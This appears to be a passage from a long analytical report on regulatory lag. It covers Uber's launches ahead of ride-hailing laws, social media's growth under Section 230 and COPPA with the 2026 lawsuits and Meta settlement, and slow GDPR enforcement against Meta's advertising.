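These percentages look very large because the starting values are low. The analysis covers 250 combinations of state and year, and most states passed no ride-hailing law in most years. The comparison between the columns matters more than the absolute figures. Lobbying was associated with much closer imitation of the bill where legislators had held no hearing, but hardly any closer imitation where they had held one. Opposing lobbyists made little difference.

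Legislators may tend to hold hearings on contested bills, which would have departed from the industry's draft anyway. Wen corrected statistically for where the companies chose to lobby, but those corrections don't explain why a legislature held a hearing. Still, the same pattern held for staff, pay and press coverage, so it probably reflects more than which bills got hearings. A legislature in a hurry, with few staff, may have had little to work from except the companies' draft.

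### What did Uber's executives know?

The Uber Files are emails, texts, presentations and other company documents from 2013 to 2017. An anonymous source leaked them to the Guardian, which shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, according to ICIJ's *About the Uber Files investigation*. Mark MacGann, Uber's former chief lobbyist in Europe, later identified himself as the source.

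In 2014, a consultant preparing Uber's launch in Poland asked MacGann for guidance. MacGann replied that there were no real case studies, and that Uber launched and a regulatory and legal storm followed. While the governments of Thailand and India were trying to shut the service down, Uber's head of global communications told a colleague that the company was simply illegal. ICIJ reported that two Uber figures described the company's approach as asking for forgiveness rather than permission.

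Uber also budgeted for the conflict. It entered 31 countries in 2014, and its proposed 2016 budget for lobbying and related work was $90 million. With an advisory firm, it listed more than 1,850 officials, research institutes and citizens' groups that it hoped to influence. One presentation showed the trouble Uber expected as a pyramid of driver lawsuits, regulatory investigations, administrative procedures and direct litigation. In several countries Uber used software to keep inspectors from finding its cars and police from reading its files.

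These documents meet the test for a strategy better than launch dates or profits could, because they show that executives knew some launches were illegal or probably illegal, expected the authorities to respond, and set aside people and money to deal with the response. The 2013 white paper and Uber's habit of staying in cities while it appealed are better evidence than the messages of how long executives expected the authorities to take.

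The leaked documents are only a selection, and one executive's rude message doesn't establish that the company had a plan. Kalanick's spokeswoman said that he had not directed illegal conduct and questioned whether many of the documents were authentic. Uber didn't deny launching without permission. It acknowledged mistakes, called its initial approach "at times too brash", and said that it had changed completely after Kalanick left in 2017.

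### Did mobilising users help?

Many accounts credit much of Uber's success to its riders. The company messaged them in the app, where they could sign a petition to the state legislature with a few taps. Wen and colleagues tested whether these petitions worked. They followed all 50 states from 2012 to 2019 and recorded the years in which ride-hailing companies asked users to petition the state government. Uber ran all of these campaigns.

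The researchers measured whether the state had passed its first law allowing ride-hailing and how many of four protections the state required: insurance above the level agreed with the insurers, fingerprint checks, an extra commercial licence for drivers, and a yearly vehicle inspection by an outside party. The companies opposed all four.

Legalisation was more than four times as likely where the companies had mobilised users, but protections were also more than 75% stricter. A one-standard-deviation increase in the companies' share of a state's lobbyists was associated with an almost 50% higher chance of legalisation and 20% weaker protections.

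The 75% increase was from a low level, so it was a smaller setback for Uber than it sounds. Among the 49 states where ride-hailing was legal by 2019, 14 required the outside inspection, ten the higher insurance, ten the extra licence and five the fingerprint checks. That is an average of 0.8 of the four protections per state, and a 75% increase on 0.8 adds 0.6. On these figures, a company that mobilised its users could expect to gain a legal market in exchange for an average of 0.6 extra rules.

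The study can't show that the campaigns caused either result, because Uber chose where to run them and may have chosen states where legislators were already planning strict rules. To reduce this problem, Wen and colleagues used protests by Airbnb hosts to predict where Uber would campaign. This should work if the protests have no other connection with ride-hailing law. But a state hostile to one kind of sharing business may well be hostile to another, so Wen and colleagues make no causal claim.

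The link between campaigns and stricter rules held even for rules passed after legalisation, which suggests that legislators weren't demanding protections as a condition of legalising. The link was stronger where elections were close and where the press had reported more on passenger safety. It appeared only in the 54% of campaigns that let users edit the message to legislators. The other campaigns, in which users could send only the company's text, were still associated with legalisation. Some riders may have used the company's petition to ask for safer rides. This explanation fits these results, but it remains a guess because nobody outside the legislatures has the messages.

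The number of signatures had no detectable effect, although the data on signatures were poor. Uber's campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while its lobbying kept growing. Wen and colleagues suggest that Uber may have learned that it could rely less on its users than on its lobbyists.

*Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids* (Deerfield and Elert, 2023) found that states that already regulated business more lightly took less time to legalise ride-hailing statewide after the first local launch, which was often illegal. A company could get a quick and favourable law in one of these states without special tactics, so its success there is weak evidence that the tactics worked.

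### Where the strategy failed

In parts of Europe, Uber offered UberPop, which used drivers without a taxi licence. It launched the service in Amsterdam in 2014 and tried to get Dutch taxi law changed to allow it. A Dutch court ruled against UberPop that December, and Uber withdrew it in November 2015 without having changed the law.

In *Institutional Entrepreneurship in the Platform Economy*, Pelzer, Frenken and Boon (2019) attribute the failure to how Uber argued its case. Uber pursued five strategies at once that didn't fit together, and the taxi lobby took advantage of the confusion. It also depended too heavily on what they call pragmatic legitimacy, the support a service gets from people who find it useful. Plenty of riders found UberPop useful, but this didn't persuade officials that it was safe, fair to taxi drivers or compatible with a long-established licensing system.

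Uber failed despite its political connections. ICIJ reported that Neelie Kroes, a former Dutch transport minister and vice-president of the European Commission, pressed a minister and other members of the Dutch government to make regulators and police back off an investigation of Uber's Amsterdam office. Kroes says she had no formal or informal role at Uber at the time.

The structure of Dutch law probably mattered as much as Uber's arguments. In the United States, a company that lost in a city could go to the state legislature, but the Dutch licensing rule was national, so Uber had no friendlier legislature above it to turn to. The rule was also fairly clear that carrying passengers for payment required a licence. In December 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a Spanish case, that Uber's service with non-professional drivers was a transport service. EU countries could therefore regulate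 it as transport, even though Uber described itself as a technology company.

UberPop was also easy to withdraw, because Uber had a service with licensed drivers in the Netherlands and passengers could keep using the app. In the terms of Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the reversal cost was low, and Uber couldn't credibly threaten that customers would lose its service. Uber also kept its place in the market, which may be why the failure did it so little lasting damage.

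Events in France were similar, but politicians were more involved. UberPop was under investigation there in 2015 when Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, told Kalanick that he would amend the law and that the interior minister had accepted a "deal". Uber suspended UberPop the same evening. The interior minister says he never heard of a deal, and Uber denies there was one, saying it acted because of violence against drivers and passengers.

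In October 2015 the police suspended UberX, Uber's main service, in parts of Marseille. MacGann appealed to Macron, and 12 days later a new order limited the ban to unlicensed drivers. In an internal update, Uber credited "intense pressure from Uber" for the change, while the authorities denied any pressure from Macron's ministry. The Dutch authorities had already drawn roughly the same line between licensed and unlicensed drivers.

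### What the survivors can't tell us

Uber's success is a poor measure of the strategy because Uber is one of its winners. Sidecar took the same risk before Uber did, but Uber outspent it, and legalisation didn't help a company that couldn't pay for growth. Sidecar closed at the end of 2015. A list of today's ride-hailing firms would leave it out, along with startups that shut down after a first warning letter and don't appear in any data.

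The statistical studies have a related weakness. Paik and colleagues included cities that Uber had entered and later left, which avoids the crudest form of the problem, but they could not include cities that Uber never tried. The state studies cover an industry that 49 of 50 states legalised, so they can show what made legalisation come sooner or the rules stricter, but they offer little evidence about what made legalisation fail.

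No large ride-hailing company waited for permission in every city, so nobody can compare Uber with a similar firm that did. The service was popular and most states had reasons to allow it, so some would presumably have legalised it later without an illegal launch. If so, the strategy brought legalisation forward and determined which companies would dominate the market when it came. These effects could still be worth a great deal to the companies.

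Uber also lost money during the gap, whereas the simple launch calculation assumes a profit. It lost more than $20 billion over more than ten years and approached profitability only in 2022. Its early expansion was an investment whose return depended on ride-hailing becoming legal and Uber winning a large share of the market. A fine based on such a company's profits during the illegal period would be zero.

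### What did the public gain and lose?

A 2016 study by Cohen and colleagues, which Paik and colleagues cite, used Uber's own data to estimate that UberX was worth almost $7 billion a year to American riders beyond what they paid, about twice what drivers received. Drivers gained flexible hours, but their terms often worsened once they relied on the income. According to ICIJ, Uber attracted drivers with bonuses and then cut the bonuses. In Cape Town, a bonus of $4 per trip fell almost to nothing between 2014 and 2015.

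The evidence on road deaths conflicts. Ride-hailing can prevent deaths by giving drunk people another way home, but it can also cause them by putting more cars on the road, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a train, cycled, walked or stayed at home. *The Cost of Convenience*, by Barrios and colleagues, describes this second mechanism and concludes that ride-hailing increased deaths. Other studies found a decrease in California and in New York City, and no change across American counties.

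Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, offer a convincing reason for the disagreement. Most earlier studies compared places before and after Uber arrived, but arrival explains less than 3% of the variation in how much people used the service, since a city might have thousands of rides in one district and almost none in another. Anderson and Davis obtained monthly trip data from Uber for areas of about 4,000 people and matched them with federal records of fatal crashes. Using actual trips, they found that ride-hailing had reduced alcohol-related road deaths by 6.1% and all road deaths by 4.0%, whereas using arrival dates gave inconsistent and statistically insignificant results.

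Their estimate is the best of the group, because it measures the thing that could affect crashes. Uber decided which data to release, but it didn't pay the researchers. They also accounted for statewide changes, such as new drink-driving penalties. The main remaining doubt is whether districts where ride-hailing grew fastest were becoming safer for some other reason.

The study *Vancouver and Uber* comes closer to testing the effect of waiting, because British Columbia kept the companies out until January 2020. It compares Vancouver with a weighted average of other cities that had followed similar trends before then. Road deaths, congestion and public transport use were all slightly higher in Vancouver, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The pandemic began two months after the companies arrived, which makes any effect hard to detect.

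Anderson and Davis value the lives saved at $2.3 billion to $5.4 billion a year, at 2019 levels of use. This is a good argument for allowing ride-hailing but a weaker one for launching illegally, because a later legal launch would also have saved lives. Launching early saved additional lives only during the extra years, and few people used the service in the first of those. Even so, a regulator who delays a life-saving service for several years does real harm to people who never find out that it would have saved them.

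These gains have to be weighed against reports of assault. Wen and colleagues report 102 alleged assaults and 395 alleged incidents of sexual harassment involving Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States in 2014 and 2015. They give no comparable figure for taxis, so we can't tell from these numbers whether ride-hailing was more dangerous. Uber's quicker background checks let it recruit drivers faster, whatever their effect on safety. Fingerprint checks took four to eight weeks, while Uber's private contractor took two to four days and looked back only seven years on certain records. Uber had promised in 2013 that its checks would be stricter than any regulator's, but it later lobbied against fingerprinting in several states.

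### The bills that came later

Taxi owners and drivers bore much of the loss. In 2024 Uber agreed to pay A$271.8 million to settle a class action by more than 8,000 Australian taxi and hire-car drivers, operators and licence holders, who said Uber knew UberX was illegal when it launched the service in 2014. The settlement averaged at most A$34,000 per claimant before legal costs. The ten-year delay made it much cheaper for Uber, because at a discount rate of 10%, A$271.8 million in 2024 was worth about A$105 million at the time of the launch. By 2024 Uber had also long been legal and established across Australia.

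Passengers who say drivers assaulted them have also sued. In September 2025 a San Francisco jury found that Uber had been negligent over a 2016 ride, but that its negligence was not a substantial cause of the passenger's harm. In February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million to a woman who said a driver had raped her in 2023. The jury held Uber responsible for the driver's conduct, but rejected the claim that the company itself had been negligent. Thousands of similar claims were pending at the time.

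These verdicts are a cost of running a ride-hailing company, and only partly a cost of launching early. Arizona had legalised ride-hailing years before the 2023 ride, so a company that had waited for the law could have faced the same claim. Employment disputes are similar. Courts in Britain and the Netherlands ruled that labour law covers Uber's drivers, while the US National Labor Relations Board treated them as independent contractors. The Australian settlement is the clearest case of a company paying for the launch itself.

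### Was it wrong?

Robert Hughes, a business ethicist, argues in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law* that breaking regulations in order to change them is presumptively wrong in a democracy. He argues that a company that wants different rules should seek them through the political process, without first using an illegal business to build support. His main reason is that a firm that ignores a costly rule gains an unfair advantage over competitors that obey it, even if the rule is a poor one. The presumption allows exceptions, such as when a political system is so corrupt that lawful persuasion has no chance.

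Ride-hailing gives this argument some support. Taxi companies had to wait weeks for fingerprint checks while Uber hired drivers in days. The white paper shows that Uber faced a similar disadvantage when competitors profited by ignoring rules, and that it complained about this before deciding to do the same. Fewer firms will obey the law if doing so means losing the market.

Kang disagrees with Hughes and sees democratic value in the practice, and there is a good case for that view. Many taxi rules protected a few licence holders at a small cost to each rider, so riders had little reason to lobby against them. Campaigning for a service that nobody has tried is also hard. A launch lets people find out whether they want it and gives them a reason to tell their representatives. This account fits the finding that long-serving mayors, who had the least to fear from voters, banned ride-hailing more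 often.

How democratic this strategy is depends largely on what happens after the launch. Where riders could write their own messages, legislators seem to have heard from people who wanted the service and also wanted it to be safer, which can fairly be called democratic participation. That description fits less well when a model bill passed without a hearing, or when a state law overrode what Austin's voters had just decided. Uber relied on both approaches, and from 2015 it moved steadily towards the one that involved fewer voters.

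## How did social media grow for two decades with few safety duties?

Uber entered cities that already had taxi laws and argued that those laws didn't apply to it. Facebook had no comparable rule to get around when Mark Zuckerberg launched it in February 2004. The US Congress had decided in 1996 that websites would generally not be liable for what their users posted. Congress had therefore created much of the gap in US regulation itself, and the companies that grew up in that gap were mostly doing what the law allowed.

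### A gap that Congress wrote

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 in response to two court decisions. In 1991 a federal judge held that CompuServe, an early online service, wasn't liable for a defamatory newsletter it had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York judge held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, because Prodigy removed offensive messages and so had acted like a publisher. This meant a service could reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all.

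Section 230 removed that incentive. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of material someone else provided, and separately protects services that remove material in good faith. In 1997 a federal appeals court applied the first protection even to a service that had received complaints about a defamatory post.

Services remain liable for their own statements, and Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal law, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. Congress did not address design choices, such as the order in which posts appear or how often a service sends notifications, because few services had such features in 1996. The Supreme Court heard a case about recommendation algorithms in 2023 but decided it without settling whether Section 230 covers them.

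The policy had a good reason behind it, since a forum that had to defend every post in court would carry far fewer posts, and small forums would suffer most. The European Union made a similar choice in 2000, although a host there loses protection if it knows about illegal material and leaves it up.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Edward Markey, one of its sponsors, had wanted a higher age, but online businesses and civil liberties groups objected. COPPA imposes no duty to make a product safe, and its data protections end at 13, so under federal law a 13-year-old on Instagram had roughly the same protection as an adult.

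COPPA covers services aimed at children, and general services only if their operators actually know that a user is under 13. Most platforms responded by banning younger children and asking for a date of birth, which a child could invent. A company that checked more carefully would have taken on legal duties, so COPPA gave companies a reason not to check. The Federal Trade Commission fined Xanga, an early social network, $1 million in 2006, but a much larger penalty, $170 million against YouTube, came only in 2019.

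### Counting the delays

The length of the regulatory lag depends on the starting date. Facebook's first users were Harvard students, and it didn't admit high-school pupils until 2005. Instagram, which matters more to the argument about teenagers, launched in October 2010. The best-known internal research on Instagram and teenage girls dates from 2019.

| Place | Early bill on the duties | Duties in force | First sanction | Facebook's launch to duties | Bill to duties |
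|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 2019 | No general federal duty by August 2026 | March 2026, under state consumer law | More than 22 years | More than 7 years |
| United Kingdom | May 2021 (draft) | July 2025 | October 2025 | 21 years 5 months | 4 years 2 months |
| European Union | December 2020 | August 2023 | December 2025 | 19 years 6 months | 2 years 8 months |
| Australia | November 2024 | December 2025 | October 2023, under an earlier law | 21 years 10 months | 1 year 1 month |

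The lag from Instagram's launch was 12 years and 10 months in the EU, 14 years and 9 months in the UK and just over 15 years in Australia. The lag from the 2019 research was about four years in the EU and about six in the UK and Australia. Counting from the research is the fairest to legislators, because they could hardly have regulated in 2004 against a harm that nobody had yet described.

Most of the delay came before anyone drafted a bill. In Britain, 17 of the 21 years passed before ministers published a draft of the Online Safety Act. The Act requires services to assess and reduce the risks they pose to children. Australia's law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Parliament passed it in just over a week, which left the public about a day to comment.

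The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks, including those to minors. Its first fine, €120 million against X, concerned misleading blue ticks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. Britain's first fine under the Online Safety Act was £20,000 against the message board 4chan for ignoring the regulator's requests for information. Australia fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer questions about child abuse material. Leaving data-protection law aside, the first large penalty for harm to young social media users came from a jury in New Mexico, although the United States has the fewest statutory duties of these jurisdictions.

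American legislators did try to regulate social media. Senator Josh Hawley's 2019 bill would have banned autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as a user keeps scrolling, but it never left committee. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it that session. California enacted a children's design code in 2022, but NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, persuaded a federal judge to block it on free-speech grounds before it took effect. The lawsuit lengthened the regulatory lag, but the companies had a real constitutional argument, so their win is poor evidence that they were stalling.

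### What did the companies know?

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing its findings in September 2021. According to one 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. That figure came from asking girls who already felt bad about their bodies what they thought the cause was. Facebook (now Meta) replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The slide shows that staff had a warning, but it doesn't prove that Instagram caused the problem, and people at Meta could honestly disagree about what it meant.

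An internal Meta experiment called Project Mercury is harder to explain away. According to a court filing by school districts that became public in November 2025, Meta found in 2020 that people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts say Meta then stopped the work and later told Congress it could not quantify harm to teenage girls. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, since people who expected to feel better without Facebook did. That is a real weakness in a trial where participants know whether they have quit, but researchers usually address it by running a better trial.

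Figueroa and colleagues' model predicts this behaviour when a product would otherwise stay on the market.

The documents also record choices about particular features. In 2019 Instagram suspended image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and some executives wanted to make the ban permanent. Zuckerberg overruled them in 2020, citing demand from users and a lack of data showing harm. One executive told him she thought this was the wrong decision given the risks. He and the executives seem to have disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. The school districts' filing describes something closer to neglect. It says Meta studied making teenagers' accounts private by default, estimated that it would lose 1.5 million teenage users a year by doing so, and took until 2024 to make the change for all teenagers.

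Kentucky's attorney general accidentally left TikTok's records readable in a 2024 complaint. They include a test of a tool for limiting screen time, which reduced average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok kept the tool and, according to the complaint, judged its success partly by whether press coverage improved public trust. TikTok called the quotations misleading and out of context.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety in its designs (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record at the same trial.

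Meta clearly knew about Section 230, and from 2019 it had evidence of possible harm. But no document made public so far shows that Meta expected slow regulation and planned around it, as Uber did in its white paper, so its conduct doesn't amount to a strategy in the same sense. Zuckerberg called for new internet regulation in 2019, though a company as large as Meta could expect to influence the rules. The record supports a charge of neglect for some of Meta's decisions, while others reflect honest disagreement.

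Children under 13 are the exception, because a law, COPPA, did exist for them. The states that sued Meta said it had estimated as early as 2015 that about four million children under 13 were on Instagram. In June 2026 the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that, if COPPA applied, Meta had not met its notice and consent requirements, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). She left for trial the question of what Meta knew about these users. If Meta did know they were under 13, it was running a legal risk much like Uber's, although that wouldn't show that it had counted on slow enforcement.

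### How much harm does social media do to adolescents?

If the harm is small or doubtful, waiting was more defensible. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they use different methods.

The first evidence came from surveys. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents. They ran thousands of defensible versions of the analysis so that the result wouldn't depend on any single choice, and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in 2022 that this average combined television with social media and boys with girls. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at up to about 0.2, which would explain about 4% of the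 variation.

Neither figure shows what causes what. Unhappy teenagers may go online more, and a third factor such as family trouble may cause both.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares students at American colleges that had Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it, as the site opened to one group of colleges at a time between 2004 and 2006. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. That was about a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job. This is the most convincing causal evidence available, but the students were adults who used Facebook without smartphones or algorithmic video.

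Experiments that pay people to stop using social media give similar or smaller results. Allcott and colleagues (2025) had about 35,000 users leave Facebook or Instagram for a week or for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that some of those experiments lasted only about a day, when people may just be missing their phones, and that longer breaks showed clearer benefits.

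Almost all of these experiments used adults. They also took people off social media one at a time, and a teenager who leaves Instagram alone may become isolated because everybody else is still there. A whole class leaving together could benefit more, but hardly anybody has tested this. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in December 2023 that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population.

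A small average effect can still affect many people. If 15% of teenagers are above some threshold for depression, and social media moves everybody 0.085 standard deviations towards depression, the share above the threshold rises to about 17%. That is roughly 500,000 more of the 25 million American teenagers. The calculation uses an effect measured in college students in 2005 and assumes that it is the same for everyone, so it shows only why a small effect may matter. If the harm is concentrated in a vulnerable minority, the average is a poor guide to how much they are harmed.

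This uncertainty was a fair reason not to ban teenagers from social media in 2019, but a weaker reason to leave notifications on at night or let strangers message children, because those settings were easy to change and change back. It also doesn't apply to sexual exploitation, where nobody disputes the harm. The companies had data that could have reduced the uncertainty, but outside researchers mostly couldn't see it.

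### Suing over the design

Lawyers for young users avoided Section 230 by suing over the product. They had a precedent from 2021, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a driver's speed. Their sons had died in a crash after one of them used the filter. Because the parents sued over Snap's own feature, their claim didn't depend on treating Snap as the publisher of anyone's post.

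The first addiction trial to test this theory took place in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on infinite scroll and autoplay, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta argued that her real complaint was about content. That is a serious objection, since an endless feed would not hold anyone's attention without content. But K.G.M. had testified that the scrolling feature itself harmed her, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl thought this was enough for a jury to consider.

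Negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care even when no statute covers social media feeds, and a jury decides what that meant in the circumstances. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours, Fortune (2026) reported, and found that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s harm. They also found that both had failed to warn of the dangers. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, according to Good Morning America, and California requires nine for a verdict.

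Under the "substantial factor" test, a jury could blame the companies even though scientists still dispute the average effect. K.G.M. didn't have to show that social media harms most teenagers, or that it was the only cause of her illness. Meta replied that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). One juror said the jury wanted the companies "to feel it".

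The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. It also awarded punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Meta's total was $4.2 million, or about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue.

New Mexico relied on consumer law instead. The New Mexico Department of Justice explains that the state deliberately sued Meta over its conduct in designing and maintaining its products, rather than as a publisher. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, which at the maximum of $5,000 each brought the penalty to $375 million. Education Week (2026) reported that the jury concluded Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. Counting violations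 makes this law much more powerful than a single injury claim, because one practice can affect thousands of people.

In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million under public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets governments sue over harm to a whole community. He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Most of the money, $420 million, is for treating young people. He also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, but set no deadline for introducing it. Courts can stretch the doctrine to cover new kinds of harm, but appeals courts have sometimes rejected this. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

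All these laws predate the conduct, so the verdicts do not impose retroactive liability in the strict sense, even if few lawyers in 2010 would have predicted them.

### What the states got from Meta

Meta settled the largest case before a verdict. A group of states sued the company in 2023 under COPPA and their own consumer laws, and four of them went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. During the second week of the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It will pay at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and others accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General (2026). Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

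The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes to Meta's products. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must hide like counts from them, offer a feed without algorithmic personalisation, and drop the cosmetic surgery filters that Zuckerberg had restored in 2020. An independent auditor will check compliance. The attorney general said the changes would come within months, which suggests that these features had been fairly easy to reverse all along.

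Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment the same day, despite concerns about workarounds to the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them, the Daily Journal reported. She also questioned whether the extra payments would ever come due, since Meta's competitors weren't parties to the case.

The full $17.1 billion equals about 31 days of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The payments run over ten years, and if Meta made them in equal instalments at the end of each year, they would be worth about $10.5 billion at signing, at a 10% discount rate. Calvert (2026) notes that the four states at trial had sought roughly $200 billion, and that Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day of the settlement. The time limits may cost Meta more than the payments do, because teenagers who reach the two-hour daily limit can move to TikTok. This helps explain why Meta urged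 its competitors to adopt similar rules, and why the limit falls to one hour if they do.

New Mexico, which did not join, won two awards totaling $942 million, or about $440 per resident, compared with at most about $53 per resident in California. But California's agreement is final, while Meta is contesting New Mexico's awards.

### Where the appeals stand

The settlement leaves individuals and schools free to sue. In May 2026 Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with Breathitt County, a rural Kentucky school district whose case was a test for about 1,200 others. The companies paid about $27 million, including $9 million from Meta, according to the Miami Herald's *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit*. If every district got the same, the total would be about $32 billion, though test cases are seldom typical. The second Los Angeles trial also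 ended early. Meta settled during jury selection on October 30, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*, and Snap settled after the trial began, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

Meta also tried to get an appeals court to rule on Section 230 before the federal trials. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges dismissed the appeals on August 10 because they had come too early. American courts generally allow one appeal, after the final judgment, so that a party can't prolong a case by appealing each ruling separately, as the privacy group EPIC explains. The judges also refused to delay the Oakland trial. About 2,400 lawsuits could therefore proceed, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230*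 (2026).

The digital-rights group EFF calls the result absurd. Section 230 says no "cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law, and EFF argues that this protects services from being sued at all, as well as from losing. The argument is strongest for small services, which may be unable to afford a trial even if they would win an appeal afterwards. Meta can afford a trial, so an early appeal would mainly have delayed the case.

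The Los Angeles verdict doesn't face the same obstacle. Kuhl refused in June to overturn it or order a new trial, and Meta and YouTube both appealed in July. California's courts could now decide whether a company can be liable for infinite scroll even though it is immune from liability for the posts users scroll through.

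## What happens when a data-protection law exists but enforcement is slow?

Most of the delay in European data protection comes after legal duties are in place, whereas most of the delay over social media in the United States came before there were any duties to enforce. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 and allows fines in the billions. European regulators eventually concluded that Meta's personalised advertising had lacked a legal basis since that date. Nearly eight years after the GDPR took effect, Meta was still appealing and hadn't paid the fine.

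Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to use personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The law lists six, and companies mostly rely on consent, contract or legitimate interest. Contract covers uses needed to supply what a customer ordered, such as a shop using an address to deliver a parcel. Legitimate interest covers other lawful purposes, unless the person's interests and rights outweigh them. People can withdraw consent, and they can object to uses that rest on legitimate interest. If a company relies on contract, they can only refuse by no longer using the service.

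Every EU country has its own data-protection authority, but a company that operates in several countries deals mainly with a lead authority in the country where it has its European headquarters. This spares companies from contradictory orders. It also sends most of the largest cases to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters there. The lead authority investigates and sends the other authorities a draft decision. If they object and can't reach agreement with the lead authority, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the authorities, settles the dispute with a decision the lead authority has to follow.

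For the most serious violations, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The maximum doesn't rise with the length of the violation. If a company with steady turnover pays the full 4% after four and a half years, the fine comes to less than 0.9% of turnover for each year of the violation. If there is a 50% chance that regulators will impose it, the expected cost is about 0.44% of turnover a year. By the earlier launch calculation, a violation is profitable if it adds more than this to annual profit, even before the company discounts the fine for the delay.

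### Meta's switch from consent to contract

Before the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, Facebook (now Meta) relied mainly on users' consent to process their data. Shortly before that date, it rewrote its terms of service and told users to accept them or leave. It argued that personalised advertising was part of the service it had contracted to provide, so it no longer needed consent. On the day the law took effect, noyb, a privacy group in Vienna led by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints against Facebook and Instagram. The group argued that Meta had merely moved the request for consent into the terms and conditions.

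In its 2021 draft decision, the Irish commission accepted that Meta could in principle rely on contract. It mainly faulted Meta for explaining its use of data poorly, and proposed fines of €59 million, according to The Irish Times' *DPC unable to fine Facebook, Instagram on basis of profits*. Other authorities objected to the draft, and the Dutch regulator pointed out that Meta earned about €211 million a day and would recover the fine in a few hours.

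In December 2022 the European board overruled the Irish commission on the main question. Meta can provide a social network without profiling its users for advertisers, even though advertising may pay for Facebook, so the profiling wasn't necessary to perform the contract. The Irish commission announced fines totalling €390 million on 4 January 2023 and gave Meta three months to comply. Only €110 million was for the missing legal basis, and the rest was for poor transparency.

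Meta clearly knew about the new rule, since it changed its terms before the rule applied. But no public document shows that it counted on a slow investigation. Its lead regulator, the Irish commission, found its legal argument persuasive and maintained that Meta had a "genuinely held belief" that it was obeying the law. Under the test for a strategy set out at the start, Meta's knowledge is well documented, but any expectation of delay or planning around it is not.

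### How much was the violation worth?

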